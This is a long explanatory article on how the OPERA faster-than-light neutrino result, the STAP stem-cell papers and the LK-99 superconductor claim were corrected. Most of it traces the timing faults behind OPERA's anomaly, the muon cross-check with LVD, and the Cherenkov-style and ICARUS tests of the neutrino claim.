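# How three extraordinary scientific claims were corrected within months: OPERA neutrinos, STAP cells and LK-99

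## The three claims and when each was corrected

The OPERA, STAP and LK-99 claims drew worldwide attention and then lost nearly all their support among specialists. In September 2011 the OPERA physics collaboration reported neutrinos travelling faster than light. In January 2014 a team of Japanese and American biologists reported that a mild acid bath turns ordinary mouse cells into stem cells, which they named STAP cells. In July 2023 a team at a start-up in Seoul reported that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature. Expert opinion turned against the OPERA claim within nine months, the STAP claim within about five and the LK-99 claim within about one.

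### What each team claimed

OPERA was a neutrino detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. Neutrinos are very light particles that pass through rock almost undisturbed. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, sent a beam of them 730 km through the ground to OPERA, a trip that takes light about 2.4 thousandths of a second. The neutrinos seemed to arrive 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) before light would have, according to Science News' *Loose cable blamed for speedy neutrinos*. CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* put the excess speed at 20 parts per million, based on more than 15,000 recorded neutrinos. Even this small excess contradicted Einstein's special theory of relativity, which says that nothing can travel faster than light.

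The STAP claim concerned pluripotent cells, which can turn into any cell in the body. Embryos contain them, and since 2006 biologists have also known how to make them from mature cells by introducing a few genes. Haruko Obokata of RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, was first author of two papers in *Nature* describing a much easier method. According to Scientific American's *"Stress-Induced" Stem Cell Findings Are Retracted*, her team exposed spleen cells from newborn mice to acid or physical pressure and reported that they became pluripotent. The second paper reported that the cells could also form placenta, which other pluripotent cells normally do not. If this had been right, biologists would have had to give up the idea that a mature cell keeps its identity unless someone intervenes in its genetic programme. Alan Trounson, a stem-cell scientist, pointed out that the body has plenty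 of acidic places, yet nobody finds pluripotent cells there.

A superconductor carries current with no resistance. Known superconductors need extreme cold or extreme pressure, and Irving (2026), in *Physicists Just Set a New World Record For Superconductors*, still described the field that way three years after LK-99. Lee, Kim and Kwon (2023), in *The First Room-Temperature Ambient-Pressure Superconductor*, claimed that LK-99 superconducts at ordinary pressure up to at least 127 °C. They posted the paper online as a preprint, before any referee had read it. A material like that could make industrial magnets and energy storage cheaper and computers faster, according to comments that the Science Media Centre collected. The claim went against a century of experience but broke no law of physics, so it faced a weaker obstacle than OPERA's claim did.

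### Terms for errors and checks

The *headline result* of a paper is the single finding that it became known for and that later work would build on. OPERA's was the early arrival of the neutrinos. The collaboration's main task was to detect neutrinos that change type in flight, and it kept reporting progress on that while the speed claim was being disproved.

All three headline results were *artefacts*, signals produced by the instrument, the sample or the analysis and not by the effect being studied. An artefact can survive thousands of measurements because more data reduces statistical error but not systematic error. *Statistical error* is the uncertainty that comes from limited data. It shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements, so four times as many neutrinos cut it in half. *Systematic error* shifts every measurement in the same direction. If a faulty clock makes each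 neutrino look 60 nanoseconds early, the average is 60 nanoseconds off whether it covers 15,000 neutrinos or 15 million.

OPERA gave its result a confidence level of "6σ", which Physics World's *Doubts grow over superluminal-neutrino result* translates as a one-in-a-billion chance of a statistical fluke. That figure depends on the list of errors used to calculate it, so it cannot allow for a fault that nobody has found yet.

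*Replication* is doing the experiment again with new data or new material. *Reanalysis* is examining the data, images or code that the original authors released, without a new experiment, as readers did when they spotted duplicated images in the STAP papers. Replication is usually the stronger test, but it can't reveal a *shared fault*, a flaw common to the original work and the check on it. In the autumn of 2011, for example, CERN sent much shorter pulses, three nanoseconds long, so that OPERA could match each neutrino to the pulse it came from. The detector recorded about 20 clean events, and they were early by the same 60 nanoseconds. CERN correctly said that the test ruled out one possible source of systematic error, but the timing signal still ran through the same bad connection.

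*Diagnosis* means identifying what produced the false signal. Failing to reproduce a result is a weaker finding, because the second laboratory may have followed the procedure incorrectly.

The last term is *prior probability*, how likely people judged a claim to be before the new evidence came in. It enters through a simple rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

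Some invented numbers illustrate the rule. Suppose a physicist puts the odds against faster-than-light neutrinos at a million to one, and thinks that one timing experiment in a hundred has a hidden fault large enough to imitate them. OPERA's result is then at most a hundred times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false, so the odds are still at least ten thousand to one against. Recording more neutrinos hardly changes those odds, because it reduces random error but not the chance of a hidden fault. Sheldon Glashow, a Nobel laureate in physics, took roughly this position, telling Science News it had always been clear to him that the results could not be true.

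Doubt about LK-99 came from the poor record of earlier claims. *Ferromagnetism and insulating behavior with a logarithmic temperature dependence of resistivity* (2023) notes that other groups had already challenged two previous claims of room-temperature superconductivity. *Synthesis of possible room temperature superconductor LK-99* (Kumar, Karn and Awana, 2023) still opened hopefully, remarking that copper seemed to have "done the magic once again", but then described a sample that did not superconduct.

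### Four dates that are easy to confuse

People who say a claim "was corrected" may mean any of four events. The first public doubt is when someone openly gives a reason for caution or disbelief. The first contrary result is a new measurement or experiment that goes against the claim. Diagnosis is as defined above. Formal withdrawal is a retraction or a corrected paper issued by the authors or the journal. The table lists all four in days from the announcement. It also has a row for the date by which specialists had largely made up their minds, since none of the four events quite marks that point.

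| | OPERA | STAP | LK-99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement (day 0) | 23 September 2011 | 29 January 2014 | 22 July 2023 |
| First public doubt | day 0 | within weeks | day 3 at the latest |
| First contrary result | November 2011 (days 39–68) | within five months; exact day unclear | end of July 2023 (day 9 at the latest) |
| Diagnosis | 22–23 February 2012 (days 152–153); confirmed 8 June (day 259) | after the retraction; sequencing results in a journal in September 2015 (about day 600) | 7–8 August 2023 (days 16–17) |
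| Expert opinion largely settled | by 8 June 2012 (day 259) | by 2 July 2014 (day 154) | by 24 August 2023 (day 33) |
| Formal withdrawal | 12 July 2012 (day 293), corrected paper | 2 July 2014 (day 154), retraction | none found |

In its press release on the day OPERA announced its result, CERN called a change to Einstein's theory an unlikely explanation and asked for independent measurements. In November, another group at Gran Sasso argued that neutrinos moving that fast would have given off a distinctive kind of radiation, which its detector had not seen. Live Science's *Loose Cable Explains Faulty 'Faster-than-light' Neutrino Result* describes the argument. A rival group's direct measurement of the speed followed on 16 March 2012, 175 days after the announcement.

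Inside Science's *Errors Reportedly Identified in "Faster than Light" Particle Experiment* (2012) reported a bad cable connection on 22 February. The next day, CERN confirmed that OPERA had found two possible sources of error, the fibre connection and a clock oscillator, which would have shifted the result in opposite directions. Nobody outside the collaboration could yet say how large either effect was. On 8 June, CERN's research director presented new timings from four Gran Sasso experiments, including OPERA, all consistent with the speed of light. Five weeks later, Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) formally corrected the result by replacing the original value in a revised version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*. The neutrinos now arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, with a statistical error of 7.4 and a systematic error of about 8, a result indistinguishable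 from no effect.

STAP was corrected in a different order, with the papers retracted about fourteen months before a journal published the gene sequencing that explained the cells. Readers found duplicated and manipulated images within weeks, and other laboratories reported trouble repeating the experiments. On 1 April 2014, day 62, a RIKEN investigation team announced that it had found Obokata guilty of two counts of misconduct. The finding concerned how the work was presented and did not establish what the cells were, although that date is often treated as the end of the affair. The question was still open at the retraction on 2 July, whose signatories wrote that they could not say "without doubt" whether the phenomenon was real. Scientific American reported that Obokata and her senior co-author Charles Vacanti still believed in it.

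LK-99 was corrected much faster than the other two claims. On day 3 the blogger telescoper (2023), in *The First Room-Temperature Superconductor*, advised caution because no referee had seen the paper, though others may well have expressed blunter doubts earlier. Before the end of July, Kumar and colleagues at India's National Physical Laboratory had followed the published heat treatment and found no sign of bulk superconductivity at room temperature. Results conflicted for a while because another group reported a sample that levitated over a magnet at a large angle. Dan Garisto, reporting for *Nature* in August 2023, dates the turning point to 7 and 8 August. On 7 August a Peking University team attributed the levitation to ordinary magnetism, and the next day a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences traced the sudden drop in resistance to copper sulfide, an impurity. Inna Vishik, a physicist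 at the University of California, Davis, told Garisto that things were "pretty decisively settled".

*Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (2023) observed in November that much of that early work was hasty, but it came to the same conclusion. So did the Korean Society of Superconductivity and Cryogenics on 13 December 2023, day 144, because it had failed to replicate the results, according to Yim (2023) in *Superconductor claims are 'baseless' say South Korean experts*. The original team had not supplied samples for the society's tests, KED Global reported in *Academics say no scientific proof for LK-99 as superconductor* (2023).

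A claim circulated in 2023 that the authors had withdrawn one of the two LK-99 preprints, but there is no sign of this on the preprint server. The first has a single version, dated 22 July 2023, with no withdrawal notice. The second, *Superconductor Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O showing levitation at room temperature and atmospheric pressure and mechanism* (2023), was revised on 29 July and again on 11 August, three days after the copper sulfide explanation appeared, but was not withdrawn. A conference abstract from March 2024, *Partial levitation, type-II-superconductor characteristic, at room temperature and atmospheric pressure in PCPOSOS*, still claims superconducting behaviour at room temperature in a sulphur-containing relative of LK-99 and cites the second preprint.

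"Corrected within months" is a fair description of expert opinion in all three cases, which shifted within 259 days for OPERA, 154 for STAP and 33 for LK-99. Other corrections took longer. The explanation of what the STAP cells were came after the retraction and took about twenty months to reach a journal, and LK-99 has apparently never been withdrawn. The date of one kind of correction therefore doesn't predict the date of another, and retractions alone don't show when experts rejected a claim or when it was explained.

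The delay matters because other people work on a false result until they know it is false. After OPERA's announcement, physicists proposed additions to known theory, including an extra dimension through which the neutrinos might have taken a shortcut, according to Scientific American's *Faster-than-light neutrinos explained*. The LK-99 claim lasted only weeks, yet *Absence of superconductivity in LK-99 at ambient conditions* (2023), a preprint from that August, already cited at least five theoretical papers on the material. Retraction does not necessarily end such work. On the day *Nature* retracted the STAP papers, two senior RIKEN researchers were still trying to reproduce the cells, and the institute had invited Obokata to help them, under video surveillance.

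## How OPERA found the fault in its own timing system

Light travels about 18 metres in 60 nanoseconds (ns). To claim that neutrinos had beaten light by 60 ns over 730 km, the OPERA physicists had to know the distance to much better than 18 metres and the timing of every clock, cable and fibre in the chain to much better than 60 ns. They got the distance right, but the timing was wrong, mainly because of a faulty connection at the underground end of an optical fibre. They did not check that connection until December 2011.

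### Timing a neutrino over 730 km

Surveyors used GPS to fix reference points at both ends of the 10 km highway tunnel through the Gran Sasso, then used conventional surveying to locate the detector relative to those points. Adam and colleagues give the distance from the target at CERN to OPERA as 730,534.61 metres, with an uncertainty of 20 cm. Light crosses 20 cm in 0.67 ns, so the distance was very unlikely to be the problem. The monitoring was precise enough to show that the April 2009 earthquake had moved the Italian site by about 7 cm.

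Time was harder to measure because the standard GPS receivers at the two laboratories were accurate to only about 100 ns, which is more than the effect itself. In 2008 the physicists therefore installed two identical, more precise systems, each with a high-grade GPS receiver and a caesium atomic clock. Both receivers track the same satellites at the same moment, so errors in the satellites' signals largely cancel in the comparison. The Swiss national metrology institute calibrated the two systems. Its German counterpart then checked the link with portable equipment and found a difference of 2.3 ns, which the analysts corrected for.

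CERN made the neutrinos by firing protons at a graphite target in bursts lasting 10.5 microseconds (10,500 ns), and any proton in a burst could have produced a neutrino that OPERA detected. The flight time of a single neutrino was therefore uncertain by up to 175 times the effect in question.

The way round this was to compare shapes. An instrument at CERN recorded how the proton current rose and fell during each burst, and the analysts added together the recordings for all the bursts that had yielded a neutrino in OPERA. The sum, scaled to one, is a function *w*(*t*), the probability that a neutrino set out at moment *t* within the burst. It has steep edges and a row of peaks and valleys. If the neutrinos travelled at the speed of light, their arrival times should show the same profile with no shift. The size of the shift is the quantity that the whole affair turned on:

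δt = (time light needs for the trip) − (time the neutrinos took)

A positive δt means early neutrinos. To find it, the analysts tried one value after another and calculated a likelihood for each:

*L*(δt) = *w*(*t*₁ + δt) × *w*(*t*₂ + δt) × *w*(*t*₃ + δt) × …

*L* has one factor for every neutrino, and each *t* is an arrival time minus the time light would take to travel from CERN. The result is the δt that maximizes *L*, and a sharper peak in *L* means a smaller statistical error. With more than 15,000 neutrinos, the error was about 7 ns.

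The analysts also worked blind, hiding the answer from themselves until they had settled the method. They deliberately ran the fit with outdated calibrations from 2006 and got a meaningless 1,043.4 ns. They then applied the up-to-date corrections, which came to −985.6 ns and left 57.8 ns. Blinding stops people from nudging an analysis towards the answer they expect, but it doesn't fix a wrong calibration. The delay in one fibre at Gran Sasso had the same outdated value before and after the unblinding.

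### What the six sigma counted

The first version of the paper, from September 2011, used 16,111 neutrinos and gave δt = 60.7 ± 6.9 (stat.) ± 7.4 (sys.) ns. For the second version, in November, the analysts left out the roughly 5% of events whose earliest signal stood apart from the rest and might have been noise. That left 15,223 neutrinos and gave δt = 57.8 ± 7.8 (stat.) +8.3/−5.9 (sys.) ns. With the two errors combined, the result was 6.2 standard errors from zero, which is why it was called "six sigma".

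The systematic part of that figure came from a list of twelve sources of error, each with an estimated size. The largest was the calibration of the instrument that recorded the protons, at 5 ns. The fibres at Gran Sasso were listed at 1 ns, but the true error there was about 73 ns. Using 73 ns would have raised the total uncertainty from roughly 9 ns to roughly 74 ns and reduced the significance of the result from six sigma to 0.8 sigma.

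Adam and colleagues looked for hidden errors by splitting their data. Arrival times differed by 16.4 ± 15.8 ns between neutrinos recorded by day and by night, and by 15.6 ± 15.0 ns between those from summer and from the rest of the running period. Results agreed between strong and weak proton bursts, and between low-energy and high-energy neutrinos. These checks were suited to finding an intermittent fault, but they all compared OPERA data with other OPERA data, so an error that was the same in every event cancelled out.

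### The short-bunch run

The strongest objection in the autumn of 2011 was statistical. The neutrinos might not have followed the proton profile as closely as the fit assumed, and a small distortion near the edges of a 10,500 ns burst could have been mistaken for an early arrival. To test this, CERN sent short pulses, or bunches, between 22 October and 6 November. They came in groups of four, with 524 ns between bunches, and let OPERA measure each neutrino's flight time directly.

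This made the beam about 60 times weaker. OPERA recorded 35 neutrinos from it, and 20 passed the selection. Their average δt was 62.1 ± 3.7 ns. The statistical error was half that of the main run, which had 15,223 neutrinos, because each event could now be timed to about 16 ns.

The second run ruled out the proton profile, the likelihood fit, the filtering of electronic noise and any effect of the long bursts on the target or the magnets as sources of error. It could not rule out a fault in the clock chain, which both runs used. The agreement between the runs probably made the result look stronger than it was, since a second method had produced nearly the same number.

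### The connector and the clock

The physicist Matt Strassler wrote the most detailed account of the search, *OPERA* (2012), using slides that OPERA members showed at a workshop at Gran Sasso on 28 March 2012. From September to November 2011, the collaboration mostly checked the data analysis and the relativity calculations. Outsiders were asking about those, but they could not have known the state of a particular plug. The collaboration turned to the timing hardware only in December.

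The suspect part of the timing chain starts on the surface, where a GPS unit sends a pulse of laser light every millisecond down 8.3 km of optical fibre. Underground, a converter box turns the light into an electrical signal. This signal sets OPERA's master clock, which sets the time for the rest of the detector. The trip takes about 41,000 ns, and the analysis has to allow for it.

To measure such a delay in a fibre, A, physicists use a second fibre, B. They send a signal down both and record the difference in arrival times, A − B. Then they send a signal down A and back up B and record the total travel time, A + B. Half the sum of the two results is the delay in A, whatever the delay in B.

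In 2006 this method had given a delay of 40,995.5 ns. Between 6 and 8 December 2011 it gave 41,068.6 ns, about 73 ns more. Within days the investigators found that the fibre's connector was not screwed all the way into the converter box. By 13 December they had tightened it, and the delay returned to its old value.

The 73 ns delay arose in the electronics. The gap in the connector was far too small to cause it directly, since light crosses a millimetre in about three thousandths of a nanosecond. In the converter box, each light pulse builds up a voltage over roughly 100 ns, and the master clock receives its signal when the voltage reaches 5 volts. With the connector partly out, less light got in, so the voltage rose more slowly and reached 5 volts later. The fibre stayed firmly in the wrong position, so the error was steady, which made it harder to notice than the on-and-off fault suggested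 by the many news reports of a loose wire.

A late timing signal made the neutrinos look early. OPERA's analysis used a delay of 40,996 ns for a pulse from the surface to set the underground master clock, but the actual delay was about 41,069 ns. The clock was therefore always 73 ns behind, and a neutrino that arrived on time got a time stamp 73 ns too early.

Around the same time, OPERA found a second fault. The oscillator in the master clock ran fast by 0.124 parts per million, or 124 ns per second. OPERA's electronics restarted their fine time count every 0.6 seconds, so the error grew from zero to about 74 ns in each cycle. Because a fast clock gives time stamps that are too late, this fault partly offset the first one, and it offset more of it for neutrinos that arrived later in the cycle.

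Once both faults are known, the published values can be corrected with simple arithmetic. The drift figures in this table are the amounts needed to get from the published values to the corrected ones, given a fibre error of 73.2 ns.

| Step (ns) | Main run, 2009–2011 | Short-bunch run, autumn 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| δt as published in November 2011 | 57.8 | 62.1 |
| Remove the fibre delay | −73.2 | −73.2 |
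| Add back what the clock drift had hidden | about +22 | about +9 |
| Corrected δt, with statistical error | 6.5 ± 7.4 | −1.9 ± 3.7 |

Both corrected values are compatible with zero. Adam and colleagues also timed the short-bunch neutrinos with a separate set of particle counters in the detector's magnets and got −0.8 ± 3.5 ns.

### Why two faulty runs agreed

The table also shows roughly when the neutrinos arrived within OPERA's 0.6-second cycle. At 124 ns per second, the drift hides 22 ns after about 0.18 seconds and 9 ns after about 0.07 seconds. So the neutrinos of the main run arrived, on average, less than a third of the way through the cycle, and those of the short-bunch run arrived even earlier. They did not spread out evenly because CERN's accelerators run on a fixed rhythm. By an unlucky coincidence, one of the accelerators' basic cycles lasts 1.2 seconds, exactly twice OPERA's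 0.6, so neutrinos kept arriving in the same part of the count.

If neutrinos travel at the speed of light, the two faults together should have made them appear to arrive about 51 ns early in the main run and 64 ns early in the short-bunch run. The physicists measured 57.8 ns and 62.1 ns. Chance raised the first figure and lowered the second, so the two results differed by only about 4 ns instead of the expected 13 ns.

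The two runs could easily have disagreed. If the neutrinos had been spread evenly over the cycle, the drift would have reduced the apparent lead in the main run by 37 ns, to only 36 ns. The short-bunch run would still have given about 64 ns, and the 28 ns gap is more than three times the combined statistical error. Strassler makes the same point and concludes that everyone would have known in November that something was wrong. He adds that the collaboration would have seen a jump in its own data if the connector had slipped between 2009 and 2010, in the middle of the main run. It had slipped in 2008, before the first neutrino in the analysis was detected.

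### Testing the diagnosis with cosmic rays

In mid-December the physicists had two faults that could explain the anomaly, but they did not yet know that the faults had been there all along. If somebody had knocked the connector in November 2011, that would not explain the data from 2009. The only earlier photograph they could find, taken in October 2011 for another reason, showed the fibre already in the wrong position. That was enough to discredit the short-bunch run, but it left more than two years of the main run unaccounted for.

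The missing history came from the Large Volume Detector (LVD), which was built to detect neutrinos from exploding stars and stands about 160 metres from OPERA in the same underground laboratory. The rock stops most cosmic rays from reaching either detector, but the mountain is thinner in one horizontal direction, towards the town of Teramo, and energetic muons (heavier relatives of the electron) get through. That direction happens to line up with the two detectors, so occasionally a single muon crosses OPERA and then LVD about half a microsecond later.

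*Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up* (Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues, 2012) describes how members of both collaborations used these muons to compare their clocks. The two groups exchanged only the times of their events. They searched some 1,200 days of common data for pairs and kept 306 muons. They wanted the time in LVD minus the time in OPERA, which would grow if OPERA's clock fell behind. The test did not depend on CERN's beam or the 730 km distance, so the suspect clock was nearly the only thing it shared with the neutrino measurement.

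| Period | Muons | Average time difference (ns) |
|---|---|---|
| August–December 2007 | 18 | 577 ± 10 |
| January–April 2008 | 14 | 584 ± 20 |
| May–August 2008 | 23 | 628 ± 11 |
| September–December 2008 | 25 | 669 ± 11 |
| June–November 2009 | 47 | 669 ± 9 |
| 2010 | 63 | 670 ± 8 |
| 2011 | 107 | 667 ± 5 |
| January–March 2012 | 9 | 567 ± 16 |

The timing difference between LVD and OPERA rose during 2008, stayed flat for more than three years, and fell back after the repair. Agafonova and colleagues combined the data up to August 2008 with those from the first months of 2012, compared them with the data from the period in between, and found a shift of 73 ± 9 ns. LVD's three clocks had stayed synchronized throughout, which suggested that OPERA's timing had shifted.

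The close match between the 73 ± 9 ns shift from the muons and the 73 ns from the fibre test is partly luck. The 23 muons from May to August 2008 average 628 ns, halfway between the low and the high level, which suggests that the connector slipped during those months. The 73 ± 9 ns figure includes all of them in the "before" group. Without them the shift is about 91 ns, with an uncertainty of about 10 ns, which is nearly two standard errors from the fibre value. The sample also has only nine muons from after the repair. The muons are therefore better evidence for when the clock was wrong, and for the direction and rough size of the error, than for its exact size, which rests on the fibre test.

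The muon data also confirmed the second fault, the oscillator's drift. Muons arrive at random moments throughout the 0.6-second cycle, so their recorded times should drift as the cycle goes on. They drifted by 114 ± 14 ns per second, compared with the 124 ns per second that the physicists had measured directly on the oscillator. The drift measured in 2012 therefore fitted data going back to 2007.

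The investigators predicted how the two faults would affect the recorded time of any particle at any point in the cycle, with the connector fully in and partly out. They then checked those predictions against particles unrelated to the neutrino beam, which gave them much stronger evidence than a suspect connector and a corrected number alone.

### The fibre that nobody rechecked

Strassler praises this detective work but sharply criticises what came before it. He argues that anyone who seems to have made a radical discovery should list every element of the apparatus that could affect it and check each one in more than one way, beginning with the connections to the master clock. By his account, the collaboration had not repeated the fibre measurement since 2007. The exact year is unclear, because Agafonova and colleagues also date the last early check, made with a portable atomic clock, to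 2007, but the November 2011 version of the neutrino paper dates it to April 2008. The later date would put the check just before the connector slipped. Either way, more than three years passed without another check, and OPERA announced its result during that time.

In the collaboration's defence, most members had no part in the speed measurement, and OPERA had to keep taking data for its main work. A reader commenting on Strassler's article suggested that nobody could touch the hardware until CERN's winter shutdown. This fits the dates, since the OPERA data in the muon study stop on 7 December 2011, during the fibre test. But it would explain only why the hardware wasn't checked in the autumn of 2011. The same records have a gap from December 2008 to June 2009, so the collaboration probably had earlier opportunities to check it.

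The collaboration's work on CERN's timing system, at the other end of the beam, counts most against it. The physicists measured the comparable delay there three times in two years. From July 2011 they left the two-way equipment running permanently and saw variations of no more than 0.4 ns. They therefore had the right method but were using it on only one half of the chain. Strassler's criticism seems justified on this point.

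Strassler's other question is harder to judge. In *How LVD Helped Solve OPERA's Mystery* (2012), he asks why nobody compared clocks with LVD before the announcement. Most of the data already existed. By the end of 2010, the two detectors had recorded 32 shared muons from before May 2008, with an average time difference of about 580 ns, and 135 from after August 2008, with an average of about 670 ns. The 90 ns jump would have been visible, though it would not have shown which detector was at fault. But someone had to think of looking for it. The two groups first compared their records to search for very large cosmic-ray showers, and found the single muons that crossed both detectors as a by-product.

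### Ten weeks of silence, and the resignations

Not everyone in OPERA had wanted to go public, and some members declined to sign the September 2011 paper. Its first version does not list several physicists whom the joint muon paper lists under OPERA, although author lists also change for ordinary reasons.

Those who did sign were careful in print. They called the result an anomaly, "deliberately" offered no theoretical interpretation, and said they were continuing in order to look for unknown systematic effects. The Associated Press, in The Christian Science Monitor's *Head of 'faster-than-light' neutrinos team resigns*, reported that the team had itself asked for independent checks. Strassler thinks this was not nearly enough. He argues that if physicists mention Einstein alongside a timing anomaly, the public will hear only about Einstein. He would have had them present the anomaly at a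 small workshop and wait for a second measurement before giving the big public talk. He concedes that the second measurement would have been the short-bunch run, which agreed with the first, so his procedure would have delayed the embarrassment by a couple of months but not prevented it.

OPERA's delay in announcing the fault is more troubling. By 13 December 2011 the investigators knew that the connector could shift their result by tens of nanoseconds, making neutrinos seem early. The public learned of it ten weeks later, on 22 February 2012. There was a respectable reason to wait, since two faults with opposite effects were confusing and a premature explanation might itself have been wrong. The muon test with LVD was also slow, because the shared muons came at a rate of only about one every four days. Strassler considered this explanation for the delay but then doubted it, because a letter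 by OPERA's spokesman, Antonio Ereditato, suggested that the work with LVD had begun only recently. Meanwhile other groups were spending time and money on experiments to confirm or refute the result. A short notice in December that OPERA had found a possible timing fault and was investigating would have helped them. Strassler calls the silence a failure of professional judgment, though perhaps not of ethics, and that seems about right.

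Some of the audience at the March workshop were hard on Ereditato. In *Opera coordinator has resigned*, a post on a mailing list for precise-timekeeping enthusiasts, Javier recalls from the webcast that Ereditato admitted to not having checked everything they could have. Two days later, on 30 March, Ereditato resigned as spokesman and Dario Autiero resigned as physics coordinator. Both resigned after a vote of no confidence by group leaders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Faster-than-light neutrino’ scientist steps down* (2012).

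The quarrel apparently predated the neutrino result. *Have superluminal claims been put to rest?* (Commissariat, 2012) cites a report in *Nature* that Autiero felt long-standing tensions in the collaboration had become impossible to resolve, and that the media attention had made them worse. Antonio Masiero, vice president of Italy's National Institute of Nuclear Physics, told Physics World that he hoped the collaboration would "find its unity" again. The resignations therefore seem to have had causes beyond the badly fitted plug.

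Ereditato remained a member of OPERA. In an August interview with Dacey (2012), *Lessons learned by leading OPERA man*, he defended the collaboration's scientific integrity but admitted he had been "naive" about how large the response outside physics would be.

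## How other detectors and known physics tested the neutrino result

Physicists outside OPERA could test the neutrino result without access to the badly seated fibre connector that caused the anomaly. They could work out what else faster-than-light neutrinos would do and time the same beam with other detectors. Theoretical objections came within days, but the first contrary timing result did not come until March 2012.

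### What earlier measurements had left open

In 1987, detectors picked up neutrinos from supernova 1987A, an exploding star about 160,000 light-years away. The neutrinos arrived within hours of the light, so their speed differed from that of light by less than two parts in a billion, a limit cited in *Measurement of the velocity of neutrinos from the CNGS beam* (Agafonova, Aglietta and colleagues, 2012). OPERA's reported excess was about 24 parts in a million, some 12,000 times larger. At OPERA's speed, the supernova neutrinos would have reached Earth about four years before the light.

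But the supernova neutrinos had energies of only about 10 MeV (million electronvolts), while those in CERN's beam averaged 17 GeV (billion electronvolts), about 1,700 times as much. If neutrinos could travel faster than light, the amount by which they exceeded its speed might also grow with energy.

The American experiment MINOS had used a beam more similar to OPERA's. *Measurement of neutrino velocity with the MINOS detectors and NuMI neutrino beam* (2007) reports timing 473 neutrinos of about 3 GeV over 734 km and finding that they exceeded the speed of light by a fraction of (5.1 ± 2.9) × 10⁻⁵. That is 1.8 standard errors above zero and less than one standard error from OPERA's value, so the MINOS result was too imprecise to refute OPERA's and, if anything, slightly supported it. Older experiments with neutrinos above 30 GeV had limited any deviation from the speed of light to 4 × 10⁻⁵,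 which was also just too loose to exclude OPERA's value.

These measurements were hard to reconcile with OPERA's claim. Amelino-Camelia (2012), in *Phenomenology of Philosophy of Science*, recalls that physicists had compared them within 48 hours of the announcement. The neutrinos' excess over the speed of light had to be almost zero at 10 MeV, rise steeply to OPERA's value and then level off, because OPERA saw no significant difference in speed between neutrinos averaging 13.9 GeV and 42.9 GeV. A law of nature could follow this pattern, but nobody had a reason to expect it.

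### Why faster neutrinos should lose energy

A week after the announcement, Cohen and Glashow (2011) raised a much stronger objection in *New Constraints on Neutrino Velocities*. They started from Cherenkov radiation, the light a charged particle gives off when it moves through a material faster than light does. Neutrinos have no charge, but they interact through the weak nuclear force. A neutrino travelling faster than light should therefore be able to lose energy by creating an electron and its antiparticle, a positron.

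An ordinary neutrino in empty space cannot do this, because energy and momentum would not both balance. A faster-than-light neutrino would have slightly more energy than its momentum accounts for. This surplus acts like a mass of √δ × *E*, where *E* is the neutrino's energy and δ = (*v*² − *c*²)/*c*², roughly twice the fractional excess in speed. To create a pair, the effective mass must be at least that of two electrons, 2*m*ₑ, which gives the threshold energy:

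*E*(threshold) = 2*m*ₑ / √δ

OPERA's result corresponds to δ = 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a threshold of about 140 MeV, and a typical neutrino in the beam had over 100 times that energy. Cohen and Glashow also considered two other kinds of emission. Emitting a single photon would be hundreds of times rarer. Creating a pair of neutrinos would require different types of neutrino to travel at different speeds, and observations of neutrinos changing type in flight had already ruled out differences as large as 10⁻²⁰.

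The rate of pair emission grows as *E*⁵δ³, and each emission takes away about three-quarters of the neutrino's energy. High-energy neutrinos therefore lose energy very fast and low-energy ones slowly. Adding up the losses along the route gives

1/*E*(arrival)⁵ = 1/*E*(start)⁵ + 1/*E*(T)⁵

where *E*(T), the cut-off, is about 12.5 GeV for OPERA's speed and distance. If a neutrino starts well above the cut-off, the term with its starting energy almost vanishes and it arrives with about 12.5 GeV. By this formula, a neutrino that starts at 40 GeV arrives with 12.5 GeV, and one that starts at 17 GeV arrives with 12.0 GeV.

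OPERA had recorded many neutrinos above 12.5 GeV, including the group that averaged 42.9 GeV, so by this argument its own data contradicted a faster-than-light interpretation, even without more precise timing. Neutrino telescopes gave even tighter limits. IceCube, at the South Pole, had reported neutrinos above 100 TeV (100,000 GeV) that had crossed at least 500 km of the Earth, and from these Cohen and Glashow derived δ < 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹. Physicists still use the method. *Electron stability constrains neutrino time delays* (2026) applies it to a neutrino of about 100 million GeV detected by the telescope KM3NeT.

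### The search for electron–positron pairs

ICARUS, a detector filled with 760 tonnes of liquid argon, was in the same underground laboratory as OPERA and received the same beam. It produced three-dimensional images of particle tracks, so an electron–positron pair pointing along the beam with no other debris would have been easy to recognise. *A search for the analogue to Cherenkov radiation by high energy neutrinos* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, 2011) describes a search for such pairs and for a shortage of energetic neutrinos. The preprint first appeared in October 2011, earlier than the November date given in news coverage.

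The group, which included Andrew Cohen, corrected a numerical factor in his and Glashow's formulas, moving the cut-off to about 13 GeV. It also simulated the neutrinos' whole journey. At OPERA's speed, a 19 GeV neutrino would travel about 490 km on average before emitting a pair. Because the rate depends on the fifth power of energy, a neutrino with twice that energy would travel only about 15 km. Neutrinos would lose their energy in a few large steps, which blurs the cut-off, but none above 30 GeV should have reached Gran Sasso.

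| Events in ICARUS | Observed | Expected at light speed | Expected at OPERA's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrino collisions producing a muon | 308 | 315 | 98 |
| Neutrino collisions without a muon | 89 | 93 | 33 |
| Muon-producing collisions depositing over 25 GeV | 25 | 18 | practically none |
| Electron–positron pairs | 0 | 0 | 7.4 million |

The beam reached ICARUS intact, and the absence of electron-positron pairs alone gave δ < 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, 2,000 times below OPERA's value. Small mistakes in the theory could hardly matter, because ICARUS should still have seen about seven pairs even if the predicted rate had been a million times too high. The search also needed no nanosecond timing, so it could not share a timing fault with OPERA.

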